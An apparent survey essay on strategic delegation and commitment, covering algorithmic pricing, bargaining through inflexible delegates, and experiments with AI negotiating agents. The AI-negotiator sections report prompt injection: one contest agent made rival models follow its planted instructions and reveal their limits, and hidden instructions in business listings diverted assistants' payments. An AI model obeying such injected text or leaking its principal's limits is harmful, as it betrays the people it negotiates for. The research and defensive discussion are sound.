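Brown and MacKay assume a short-sighted rival to rule out ordinary collusion. If the rival is patient, the same prices are still an equilibrium but no longer the only one. The rival earns 0.76 whether or not it goes along, but if it refuses, the firm's profit falls from 1.21 to 0.82. A patient rival might therefore keep refusing until the firm revised the program, which suggests that the firm would have to share more of the gain than the model implies.

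The rule also works only if the rival knows it. A rival that tried a price of 2.10 would see the program charge 1.37, and would have no reason to expect it to charge 1.93 in response to 2.15. Brown and MacKay therefore consider a rival that knows nothing about the program and keeps moving its price in whichever direction has recently raised its profit. Against such a rival, the firm can use a smoother rule and always charge a fixed percentage of the rival's price.

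With instant reactions, the best percentage is about 92%. The program follows the rival's price changes, so the rival gains few customers by lowering its price and loses few by raising it. The rival learns that higher prices are more profitable and ends up charging 1.73 and earning 0.87, while the firm charges 1.60 and earns 1.07. In a simulation with α at 0.7, this took about 20 periods. The firm never had to disclose its program, because the rival learned how to respond from its own profits. In the two-move game, the target of a threat had to know about it before making his only move.

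Other rules work too. If the program instantly matches the rival's price, both firms charge 2.00 and earn 1.00, so a strongly committed firm prefers this harsher rule. With ten rivals instead of one, prices under the original rule are still 18% above the competitive level.

### When every seller has a program

In their earlier paper, Brown and MacKay analyze markets in which no firm has a speed advantage because all have fast programs that respond to one another's prices. The firms commit to these programs for a short time. If any firm's program depends on a rival's price, competitive prices are not an equilibrium, and simple rules like the fixed percentage can sustain prices as high as collusion would. If firms can choose how often to change prices, they choose different speeds. Brown and MacKay link this to the theory of managers' contracts and argue that investing in pricing technology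 makes the commitment credible.

Other models also let firms revise their programs, but only occasionally. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, assumes that firms are committed to their programs in the short run, that rivals may discover each other's programs over time, and that firms can then change their own. He concludes that under certain conditions programs "inevitably" lead to collusion.

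Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, object that Salcedo proves this only for the limiting case in which revisions become extremely rare. At an interest rate of 5%, even a case somewhat short of that limit could mean one revision every 180 years. In their own model, sellers revise their programs at random times, perhaps five times a year. The programs are fixed between revisions, and a seller about to revise can discover the other's program by quickly testing different prices.

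Suppose two sellers each choose between a high price and a low one. Each earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

1. Seller A's program always charges the low price.
2. Seller B installs a program that copies A's price. B still earns 1 for the time being.
3. When A next revises its program, it can earn 1 by charging the low price or 2 by charging the high one, because B's program will copy either. A therefore installs a copying program as well and starts it at the high price.
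4. Both prices stay high, and neither seller gains by changing its program.

With these payoffs, Lamba and Zhuk prove that prices always end up high if each seller responds only to the other's current program. When more than two prices are possible, at least one seller eventually earns roughly half the monopoly profit or more. But if sellers can also respond to the whole history of past programs, patient sellers might keep competing, although Lamba and Zhuk consider the strategies this requires too complicated to be realistic.

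Both copying programs contain an implicit threat to match a price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that commitment can raise prices without such a threat. The first seller in a market installs a "no-regret" learning program and then leaves it alone. Over time, such a program earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned. A second seller then enters and looks for a profitable way to price against the program.

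Prices are near the monopoly level even if the second seller draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and so cannot threaten the first. Numerical results suggest that prices are at least 74% of the monopoly price. Both sellers share in the profit, so the first has no strong reason to replace its program. The first seller has committed to a method of learning, whereas Brown and MacKay's firm commits to a particular response to each price its rival sets. The proofs assume that total demand stays the same however high prices go, which makes high prices more attractive than in most markets.

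### Evidence from online shops and petrol stations

Brown and MacKay used their data on allergy medicines to simulate the effect of differences in pricing speed. These differences raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%, compared with a market where all five retailers set prices at the same time. These estimates depend on the model being right. The price gaps between fast and slow retailers are consistent with it, but slower retailers could also be charging more because their customers are more loyal or search less.

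The best-known study of a real market covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt software because its market is already changing, so they used adoption by its parent company to help isolate the software's effect. In a 2020 draft, they reported that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. This suggests that the software did more than predict demand or cut costs, since those improvements would also have benefited stations without competitors.

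Assad and colleagues found in a 2020 working paper that, in markets with two gas stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted pricing software but rose by 28% when both did. This is evidence against Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, in which a single fast program is enough to raise margins. The result fits models in which both sellers have programs, but it also fits learned collusion, and margins alone don't show which explanation is right.

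Software can also start price wars. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after online sellers adopt repricing tools. The adopters cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Some sellers responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting one eventually raised market prices by 11.4%.

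The resulting cycles resemble those in an older theory, in which firms repeatedly undercut each other until one raises its price again, and each firm decides afresh at every turn. A model in which sellers delegate to fixed strategies fits the data better. This is more direct evidence of commitment than the German margins, but it comes from comparing two models rather than from observing sellers who could not change their programs, and the cycles were still rare.

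High prices can arise without commitment or threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales while ignoring competitors. If the firms' prices happen to rise together, each firm loses few customers and wrongly concludes that customers care little about price. Each then raises its price again, and the pattern continues. Prices can reach the monopoly level, and simulations based on apartment rents in Greater Boston also produced prices above the competitive level. A regulator who saw only high prices and widespread use of pricing software might mistake this for commitment or collusion.

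Learning programs do not always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines simulations with Amazon data and finds that programs that also set advertising spending can settle on prices below the competitive level when searching takes shoppers a lot of time or effort.

Language models have also coordinated with each other in experiments. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which the models fixed prices, and another by Lin and colleagues in which they divided a market. Neither experiment tested what an owner gains from being unable to intervene.

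### A retailer that lost sight of its rivals

The clearest field evidence that commitment raises prices comes from a firm that became slower to react to its rivals' prices. Australia's five largest petrol retailers used to share all their stations' prices every 15 or 30 minutes through Informed Sources. The competition regulator suspected this helped them coordinate, and sued. Coles, one of the five, left the service in April 2016 under a settlement. The other four continued to exchange prices, and Informed Sources sent people to record the prices at most of Coles's stations every day.

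Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, argue that Coles's ignorance worked as a commitment. Coles could no longer react quickly, so its rivals knew that any price Coles posted would last for a while. This matches the "speed only" case in Brown and MacKay's table, where the slower firm charges the most and both firms earn more than under ordinary competition.

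A 2023 draft by Byrne and colleagues reports the changes in Melbourne, using daily prices at 682 stations from May 2015 to December 2017.

| | Coles | The other four retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin per liter | up 5.9 cents | up 3.4 cents |
| Market share | down 33% | up 45% on average |
| Daily profit | up 4% | up 38–77% |

Coles also began to change its prices less often than its rivals. After the settlement, all five retailers raised their margins, and Coles raised its own the most, as the theory predicts. The regulator had expected the settlement to increase competition.

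The study provides stronger evidence for the effect of losing information than for commitment. Byrne and colleagues show that some models of collusion make the same predictions. In a later paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), they analyze platforms like Informed Sources as tools for coordination and warn that removing only one participant may not disrupt that coordination. Coles's commitment came from missing data, so a firm that can still watch its rivals would have to bind itself in some other way.

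If giving up the service's information was profitable, Coles or one of its rivals could have left years earlier. Byrne and colleagues suggest that each retailer would have preferred a rival to leave. In their simple two-firm model, the firm that keeps its information gains four and a half times as much as the firm that gives it up.

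## Negotiating through an agent who may not concede

Two negotiators who both commit to high demands may get nothing, whereas two shops that both commit to high prices still each sell something. The risk of getting nothing is greatest when each negotiating side sends a delegate with a limited mandate, who has no authority to accept less than a set minimum.

### Leaving the last chance to the other side

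In most negotiations, both sides prefer any deal within some range to no deal. Schelling pointed out in his 1956 essay that each side would therefore concede if it had to, and that each knows this about the other. Talks end when one side concedes because it believes the other will not. If one side's delegate visibly cannot concede, the other side must concede to get a deal.

Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which a court considers who was last able to prevent an accident. A negotiator who has lost the power to concede leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid a breakdown.

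Union officials may limit their own power to concede. If they want a wage of $2 and expect the company to offer $1.60, they can persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The officials then cannot accept $1.60 without losing their positions. An American administration negotiating abroad is in a similar position if the law limits what it can offer and Congress will not meet in time to change the law. Some trucks carried signs stating that the driver did not control the alarm and lock, so robbers had no reason to threaten the driver.

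Both sides can use the tactic, however. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and can each sign a binding final offer. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, and the offers are incompatible, there is no sale.

### Two principals divide 10

Suppose two principals have 10 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each sends either a flexible delegate or an inflexible one, who may not accept less than 7. The principals choose at the same time, and neither can override her delegate afterwards.

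| Principal 1 sends | Principal 2 sends | Principal 1 gets | Principal 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 5 | 5 |
| Inflexible | Flexible | 7 | 3 |
| Flexible | Inflexible | 3 | 7 |
| Inflexible | Inflexible | 0 | 0 |

If principal 1 could visibly choose first, she would send the inflexible delegate. Principal 2 would send a flexible one, since 3 is better than nothing, and the talks would succeed. When they choose at the same time, there is one equilibrium in which principal 1 gets 7 and another in which principal 2 does, but they have no way to know which of them should give way.

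In the symmetric equilibrium, both principals randomize. If the rival sends an inflexible delegate with probability p, a flexible delegate earns an average of 5 − 2p and an inflexible one earns 7 − 7p. These are equal when p is 0.4. Both delegates are then inflexible 16% of the time, and the negotiation ends in an impasse, meaning the two sides fail to agree even though some agreement would have benefited both. Each principal expects 4.2, less than the 5 she would get if both always sent flexible delegates. But if only one principal always sent a flexible delegate, she would still expect 4.2, because her rival would still send an inflexible one 40% of the time.

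A higher minimum makes matters worse. It increases the reward for being the only inflexible side, so each principal takes the risk more often.

| Delegate's minimum | How often each principal sends an inflexible delegate | Talks that fail | Each principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

### Why principals may demand everything

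Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen asked in 2008 what happens when the two sides can choose their own minimums and a commitment costs a little to make. Pei (2025) sets out the argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, and it also works for the division of 10.

1. A minimum of 5 or less is not worth paying for, because a flexible delegate would do at least as well for free.
2. If both sides see this, neither will set a minimum of 5 or less, so any two inflexible delegates will clash.
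3. A minimum of 7 is then worse than a gamble in which the principal demands all 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise sends a flexible delegate. Against a flexible rival, the gamble brings 8.5 on average instead of 7. Against an inflexible rival, a minimum of 7 brings nothing, while the gamble does no worse and costs less.
4. The same reasoning rules out every other minimum between 5 and 10.

Each principal therefore either stays flexible or demands everything. If a mandate costs 0.1 and always holds, one principal may take the whole 10 while the other stays flexible. In another equilibrium, each principal demands everything 98% of the time, so 96% of talks fail.

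Less reliable mandates can make talks more likely to fail, because they can give both principals a reason to demand everything. If mandates always held, a principal facing an inflexible delegate would gain nothing by sending another, so one side could give way. Suppose instead that each mandate holds only half the time, perhaps because the delegate may lose her nerve, and that two delegates who are both free to compromise split the 10 equally. A principal who stays flexible against an inflexible rival then expects 2.5, since the rival's mandate may not hold. If she demands everything too, she expects 3.75, minus the small cost of the mandate. Both principals therefore demand everything, and a quarter of the talks fail. The failure rate would be 81% if mandates held 90% of the time, and 1% if they held 10% of the time.

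People in experiments have been less greedy. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) found that most participants committed to a roughly equal split and, with practice, almost always reached a deal.

The prediction of impasse also depends on the rules of the negotiation. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the 2008 result applies when the parties can commit only before talks begin. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments instead lapse at random times. The two sides start with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment lapses, so the deal is delayed but not lost. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. For more than two parties, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree but never exists under majority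 rule, presumably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

Precedent may help as well. In Pei's own model, the same two sides bargain repeatedly, and their last division becomes the default whenever both are flexible. A side that stays flexible risks letting its rival take everything and set a precedent, but it can protect itself by committing to half. Pei shows that if both sides are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both demand half almost every time. The proof does not establish that real bargainers would reach one of these equilibria.

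### When a delegate can concede at a price

Few mandates are absolute. A union leader, for example, can accept less than she promised and risk losing the next election. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model (explained in Dutta's 2012 *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*), both sides state their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns how much it would lose, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer.

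In the simplest version, backing down costs either nothing or more than any deal is worth. Each side hopes to be the only one that cannot back down. If each has a 20% chance of facing the high cost, a given side is in that position 16% of the time, while neither can back down only 4% of the time. This makes aggressive demands tempting when the high cost is unlikely. Dutta shows that if the probability of the high cost is above zero but below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse. At higher probabilities, impasse is possible but not inevitable.

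Impasse arises partly because each side's cost of backing down is secret. Dutta considers what happens if costs can take any value within a range and both sides learn each other's costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedy demand may then backfire, because the more a principal asks for, the more likely her rival is to hold firm. A rival who gives in to a demand for 8 gets 2 minus his cost of backing down, so he will give in only if that cost is below 2. If the demand were 6, he would give in at any cost below 4. When both sides face the same cost, this effect rules out impasse.

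If the costs of backing down are known from the start, a high cost becomes an advantage. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, found that a bargainer's share rises with her marginal cost of backing down, which is what she loses by conceding a little more. In a similar model by Dutta, suppose two principals are dividing 10 units, and each loses an extra 1 for every unit conceded. If principal 1 demands 9 and principal 2 demands 5, their demands exceed the total by 4. Principal 2 would get 1 by giving in but lose 4, so he refuses. Principal 1 would get 5 and lose 4, so she gives in and keeps only 1.

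Principals who foresee this make compatible demands, so neither has to back down. With equal costs of 1 per unit, neither can get more than about 6.7. If principal 1's cost rises to 3 per unit, she gets between 6 and 8. As both costs grow very large with that 3-to-1 ratio fixed, her share approaches 7.5, three times her rival's. Chlaß and Miettinen similarly summarize the research as showing that when both sides know the costs and can choose whether to incur them, commitment typically affects who gets what, not whether they reach a deal.

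A principal who wants leverage without much risk of impasse might therefore prefer a mandate that is difficult rather than impossible to exceed. But the other side would have to know how difficult it is, and the principal has an incentive to exaggerate.

### Imitating a stubborn negotiator

A delegate may falsely claim that she has no authority to go lower. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study bargainers who each have some chance of being stubborn, which means never changing their demand. Those who are willing to compromise imitate the stubborn ones, because a bargainer who reveals that she can compromise soon has to accept her rival's terms. This creates a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

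Suppose A demands 7 out of 10, B demands 6, and each week of delay reduces the value of a deal by about 10%. A would get 4 by giving in now, so she loses about 0.4 by waiting a week, but she gains 3 if B gives in first. She breaks even on waiting if B gives in at a rate of about 13% a week. B would get only 3 by giving in now, so he loses about 0.3 by waiting a week. He also gains 3 if A gives in first, so he breaks even if A gives in at a rate of about 10% a week.

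Suppose also that each side initially sees a 5% chance that the other is truly stubborn. The longer B holds out, the more likely it seems that he is stubborn, and after about 22 weeks A would be sure. Since A gives in at a slower rate, B would need 30 weeks to be sure about her. These times cannot differ in equilibrium, because if B knew that A was about to become certain and give in, he would stop conceding shortly beforehand. For both to become certain at the same time, A must give in at the very start with probability 53%. If neither side has given in after 22 weeks, both are truly stubborn and the impasse is permanent.

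A is weaker because she asked for more. In general, a bargainer is stronger if she demands less, if her rival is more impatient, and if she is more likely to be truly stubborn.

Delay disappears as stubborn bargainers become very rare. If the chance of stubbornness in the example were 0.1% instead of 5%, A would give in immediately 82% of the time. Abreu and Gul also show that when there are many kinds of stubborn bargainers, all very rare, the shares depend on patience. A side that loses 5% a week from delay gets twice as much as an opponent that loses 10%.

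### What a delegate without discretion gives up

Even when an inflexible delegate does not cause an impasse, she may miss a better deal. Schelling described two neighbors who each think a scout troop is worth 8 hours of their time a week. Running it would take one of them 10 hours, so neither will do it without getting something in return. If one ran the troop in exchange for 5 hours of gardening by the other, each would come out 3 hours ahead. Delegates with authority to discuss only the scout troop could not make that trade.

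A principal sometimes wants this restriction. If one country in talks about tariffs on cheese and cars threatens a punitive tariff on something else, the other country's representatives cannot give in to the threat if they may discuss only cheese and cars. Trading across issues can also weaken a commitment. A union that has promised its members $2 can retreat without admitting it if the company offers fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. The company knows this, so it has less reason to believe the union will hold out for $2.

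A fixed minimum also prevents a delegate from using what she learns during the talks. In the division of 10, suppose the rival can get either 2 or 4 elsewhere, with equal probability, and will refuse anything less. A delegate who learns which it is will take 8 or 6, for an average of 7. A principal who must fix the demand beforehand can ask for 8 and get a deal half the time, for an average of 4, or ask for 6 and always get it.

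*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) observes that principals usually give a delegate discretion because her information is valuable. They limit that discretion because her preferences differ from theirs. The paper finds that, under reasonable conditions, offering the other side a range of options instead of a single proposal can leave both sides better off.

### Public demands in politics

Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from individual cases. Dutta describes a dispute in which the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare made incompatible public demands about an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew at first which side the public would take. Hazare's campaign then attracted unprecedented support, so backing down would have damaged his credibility with a huge following. Rallies, polls and news reports made both sides' positions clear before either had to decide. The government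 had less sympathy to lose and eventually gave way.

The outcome fits the theory that the side with more to lose by conceding gets the better deal. But the crowds also put direct pressure on the government, which might have given way even if Hazare had been free to compromise. Dutta cites the US debt ceiling disputes under Presidents Clinton and Obama as similar cases, in which lobbying groups made it damaging for elected leaders to back down.

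As Schelling admitted, an observer can also seldom tell whether a negotiator who limits her own power to concede is doing so deliberately, or by intuition or accident. A union leader who stirs up the members before wage talks may be trying to reduce her own authority, or she may just agree with them.

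## AI negotiators told not to concede

A principal can give an AI agent a limited mandate in one sentence, such as "accept nothing below $7,000." Unlike a union leader, the agent has no job to lose, so the mandate binds only if the agent follows its instructions.

### Whether an agent keeps to its limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including cars and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Sellers were told not to sell below the wholesale cost, and buyers were told not to exceed a budget, which ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. The table shows how often some of the models broke these limits.

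| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The lowest budget was below the seller's cost, so the agents should have made no deal. Qwen2.5-7B still sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of these cases.

Newer models rarely make this mistake. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a seller who makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer who resells it for 60 and privately knows whether demand is high or low. The two trade offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both agents were told to reject any contract that would lose money. When each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, the oldest group accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, the middle group 0.6%, and the flagship models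 (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max) never. When the flagships bargained with one another, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

But these limits marked the point at which a deal became a loss. An inflexible delegate must also turn down deals that its principal would accept, as Schelling's house buyer had to refuse to pay $17,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. Neither experiment told an agent to do this. A model that never accepts a loss might still accept a small profit that its instructions forbid, especially if it is also told to earn as much as it can.

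Some models seem inclined to concede. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected, while the language models tended to concede to win acceptance. The tendency varies by model. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), where agents could exchange only numbers, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04 on an index of how rigidly it held its position. People scored about 0.60 to 0.65, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller.

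A general instruction to be tough may not change much. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week and could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the prices sellers got, their chances of a sale, or the prices buyers paid. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy.

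The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and bought them for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Liang and Xu likewise found that GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller than GPT-5-mini and kept more of the gains. A principal who wants a tougher delegate might do better to choose a different model than to write a sterner prompt, but would still need to show the rival which model it had chosen.

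### Talking an agent out of its mandate

An agent that keeps to its limit in ordinary bargaining may exceed it when a rival deliberately pressures it to. The simplest attack is to ask what the limit is. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked. Sellers then raised their offers toward the disclosed budget, sometimes above the retail price, and buyers accepted.

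Prompt injection, a more deliberate attack, did well in the largest contest between AI negotiators. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, including over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. One of the best agents at claiming value for itself put instructions in its messages that the other side's model followed as if they came from its own user. This made rivals reveal the offers they were prepared to make. The agent then asked "How am I supposed to do that?" whenever a rival proposed worse terms than it had revealed.

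Its designer, Taivo Pungas, works for Pactum, a company that supplies AI negotiators. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'*, Pungas reports that cruder methods, such as asking a rival to repeat its offers or slowly proposing worse terms, also often exposed the rival's limit.

A commitment can survive a leak of the agent's prompt. In Schelling's example, the seller knew that the house was worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the buyer's bet still worked. A leak undoes the commitment when the mandate is a bluff and the prompt also contains the real minimum. A principal can avoid this by giving the agent only the figure it must insist on.

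The problem is more serious if a rival can replace the agent's instructions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants shopped for customers among restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses hid false system instructions in their descriptions. These often diverted all payments from assistants running GPT-4o and two small open models, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment did not test whether an assistant would hold a price, but a model that follows a stranger's instructions about whom to pay could also follow them about price.

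Even a low failure rate can be a problem, because a rival can keep trying. If an agent gives way to one attempt in 20, and each attempt is independent, a rival who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A round of bargaining between AI agents takes seconds, so repeated attempts take little time.

The principal can reduce this risk by enforcing the limit outside the language model. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models add an automatic check that blocks unprofitable contracts, and they suggest that such checks might also work as credible commitments. A principal could set the check to block anything below 7 instead of anything below break-even. The language model would still negotiate, but if the other side persuaded it to accept 6, the check would block the contract.

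### Negotiators already at work

Companies already use AI negotiators with fixed limits. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and an agent called FishBargain haggles for people selling second-hand goods on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Systems like Pactum's give the agent a range of permissible terms and rules to fall back on.

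Firms adopt these systems mainly because negotiating so many small contracts by hand would cost too much. They generally add other controls, such as a manager's approval or a procedure for referring difficult cases to staff. These controls let the firm override the agent, so a supplier who hears that the agent cannot pay more can ask for someone who can. The agent's limit may still hold in practice if the contract is too small for anyone to spend time on it.

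### Whether the other side gives way

Liang and Xu came closest to testing the commitment effect in an experiment that varied how patient each agent was. They might tell an agent in its prompt that each round of delay would cost it 10% of its profit, or 60%. They gave both agents both figures. A more patient agent can hold out longer, so its rival should offer it better terms.

| Cost of delay per round | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
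|---|---|---|
| Buyer 10%, seller 60% | about 91% | 70.9% |
| Buyer 60%, seller 10% | about 13% | 40.2% |

The agents moved in the predicted direction, but only about 40% as far as the theory says they should.

The principal can also delegate strategically by telling the agent that delay costs more or less than it really does. When delay really cost the principal 30% a round, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their prompts put the cost at only 10%, which made them more patient. But when delay really cost 10%, five of the nine earned more as buyers if their prompts made them less patient than their principals, perhaps because they settled sooner.

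The experimenters told both agents the figures, so neither had reason to doubt them. In a real negotiation, someone who announces a final offer may be bluffing. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for personal AI agents, includes opponents who bluff this way and give in after two firm refusals. An agent that believes every such claim will overpay, but if it ignores them all, it will sometimes lose a deal by pushing an opponent who cannot concede more. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers kept asking for discounts until they ran out of rounds, even after the seller had stated a firm minimum. This was most common among weaker models with low budgets.

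The rival must act on the claim as well as believe it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents used it accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the terms. A delegate might therefore gain as much by opening with a high demand as by proving that it cannot concede.

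Some agents give way even when the other side has not committed to holding firm. In Bansal and colleagues' market, assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. A firm selling to such an assistant gains more from replying quickly than from being unable to concede.

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) observe in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that little is known about how people respond to AI negotiators, even though AI agents increasingly bargain for firms. People might concede sooner to a program because they assume it cannot change its position, or they might assume that someone behind it can change it.

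### When a firm position becomes coercion

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an assistant's commitments can coerce the people who deal with it. Suppose a customer's assistant threatens to post a damaging review unless a plumber halves the bill, and nobody can stop it from carrying out the threat. It would not help the plumber to appeal to the customer's conscience or point out a mistake.

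Refusing to pay more than a set price is milder. It leaves the plumber no worse off than if the customer had never called, and many shops refuse to haggle without anyone calling it coercion. The objection is stronger when the other person has no good alternative. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats them badly. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites an experiment with human negotiators by Sinaceur and Tiedens, in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. If commitment works the same way, it will be most effective against the people least able to refuse.

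An institution that tells its AI agent not to concede can make matters worse by hiding its appeals process. In one *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* scenario, an institution's agent claims that its offer is final and that there is nobody to appeal to, although an appeals process exists. The institution gains the bargaining advantage of an inflexible delegate while keeping the power to override the agent's decisions.

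### When both sides send tough agents

The competition shows why using a tough agent is risky. Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each prompt for warmth and for dominance (how forcefully it told the agent to pursue its own interests). Dominant agents reached fewer deals, but got better terms in those they reached. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal, but reached more deals and did better overall.

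Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off among sellers. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but completed so few sales that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned more in total.

Neither result shows what happens when two inflexible agents meet. Vaccaro and colleagues related each outcome to one agent's prompt, not to the combination of both agents' prompts. The forceful prompts may also have been worse in other respects. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, many talks failed because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so those failures were not impasses.

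Liang and Xu's agents rarely failed to agree. When each round of delay reduced both sides' payoffs by only 10%, they took 3.4 rounds on average, longer than with any other combination of rates, and still agreed 98% of the time. But a patient agent can eventually concede, whereas two agents that must each get at least 7 out of 10 can never agree. Liang and Xu did not study the case in which both principals choose their agents' patience strategically, leaving it for future research.

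### A direct test

None of these experiments compares results when the rival knows the delegate has been told not to concede with results when the same instruction is kept secret. That comparison would isolate the commitment effect, because only the rival's knowledge would differ.

The experiment could use the earlier division of 10. One agent would have orders to accept no less than 7, enforced by a separate program. The experimenter would show the rival these orders in some negotiations and hide them in others. If commitment works, the rival should accept a share of 3 more often when it has seen the orders, and fewer talks should fail. In a further version, the agent would claim to have such orders but be free to accept less. If the rival accepted 3 just as often, it would be responding to the claim rather than to an actual commitment.

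The experiment should also vary what the rival could get elsewhere. The method in *Personality engineering with AI agents* suits this because it tests every combination of conditions. A rival that could get 4 elsewhere should refuse an offer of 3. If it accepted, its earlier concessions would look like a general readiness to agree rather than a sensible response to a commitment.

Finally, both principals could choose between a flexible and an inflexible agent without seeing each other's choice. If they followed the theory's symmetric equilibrium, 16% of talks would end in an impasse. The experimenter could then let each principal override its agent. An inflexible agent should lose most of its advantage if its rival knew about the override.

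## Laboratory experiments on choosing through a delegate

Economists tested strategic delegation on people long before AI negotiators existed. Participants in these experiments earn money based on the decisions of a delegate, who may be another participant or a program. The results are hard to interpret because delegating can change people's behavior for reasons unrelated to influencing a rival. For example, someone who programs a delegate has to think ahead, and someone who has another person make a stingy offer may feel less guilty.

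### Bargaining through another person

Face-to-face bargaining works very well in the laboratory but often breaks down outside it. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suggested that the difference arises because principals outside the laboratory usually send agents. In their experiment, the two sides missed substantially more of the available gains when agents did the bargaining. This fits the prediction that tough delegates cause impasses. But agents can bargain badly for other reasons, so the losses alone do not show that principals were trying to commit.

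*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The two-move game is a simple version with only two possible offers, and in theory only the responder needs a delegate.

The experiment found nearly the reverse. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether delegating was optional or required. Responders got a smaller share when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not see.

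The proposer's delegate was not a commitment device, so the theory does not explain this gain. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, suggest another explanation, that responders may hesitate to punish a stingy proposer if refusing would also hurt the delegate. A principal who sent a program would not have this protection, because a program earns no pay.

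The responders' loss is more relevant to the theory. Koçkesen and Ok argued that player 1 should assume that any delegate player 2 pays for is tough, because hiring a weak one would be pointless. Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers seem to have assumed the opposite, that a delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer, and a responder cannot correct that belief with a secret contract.

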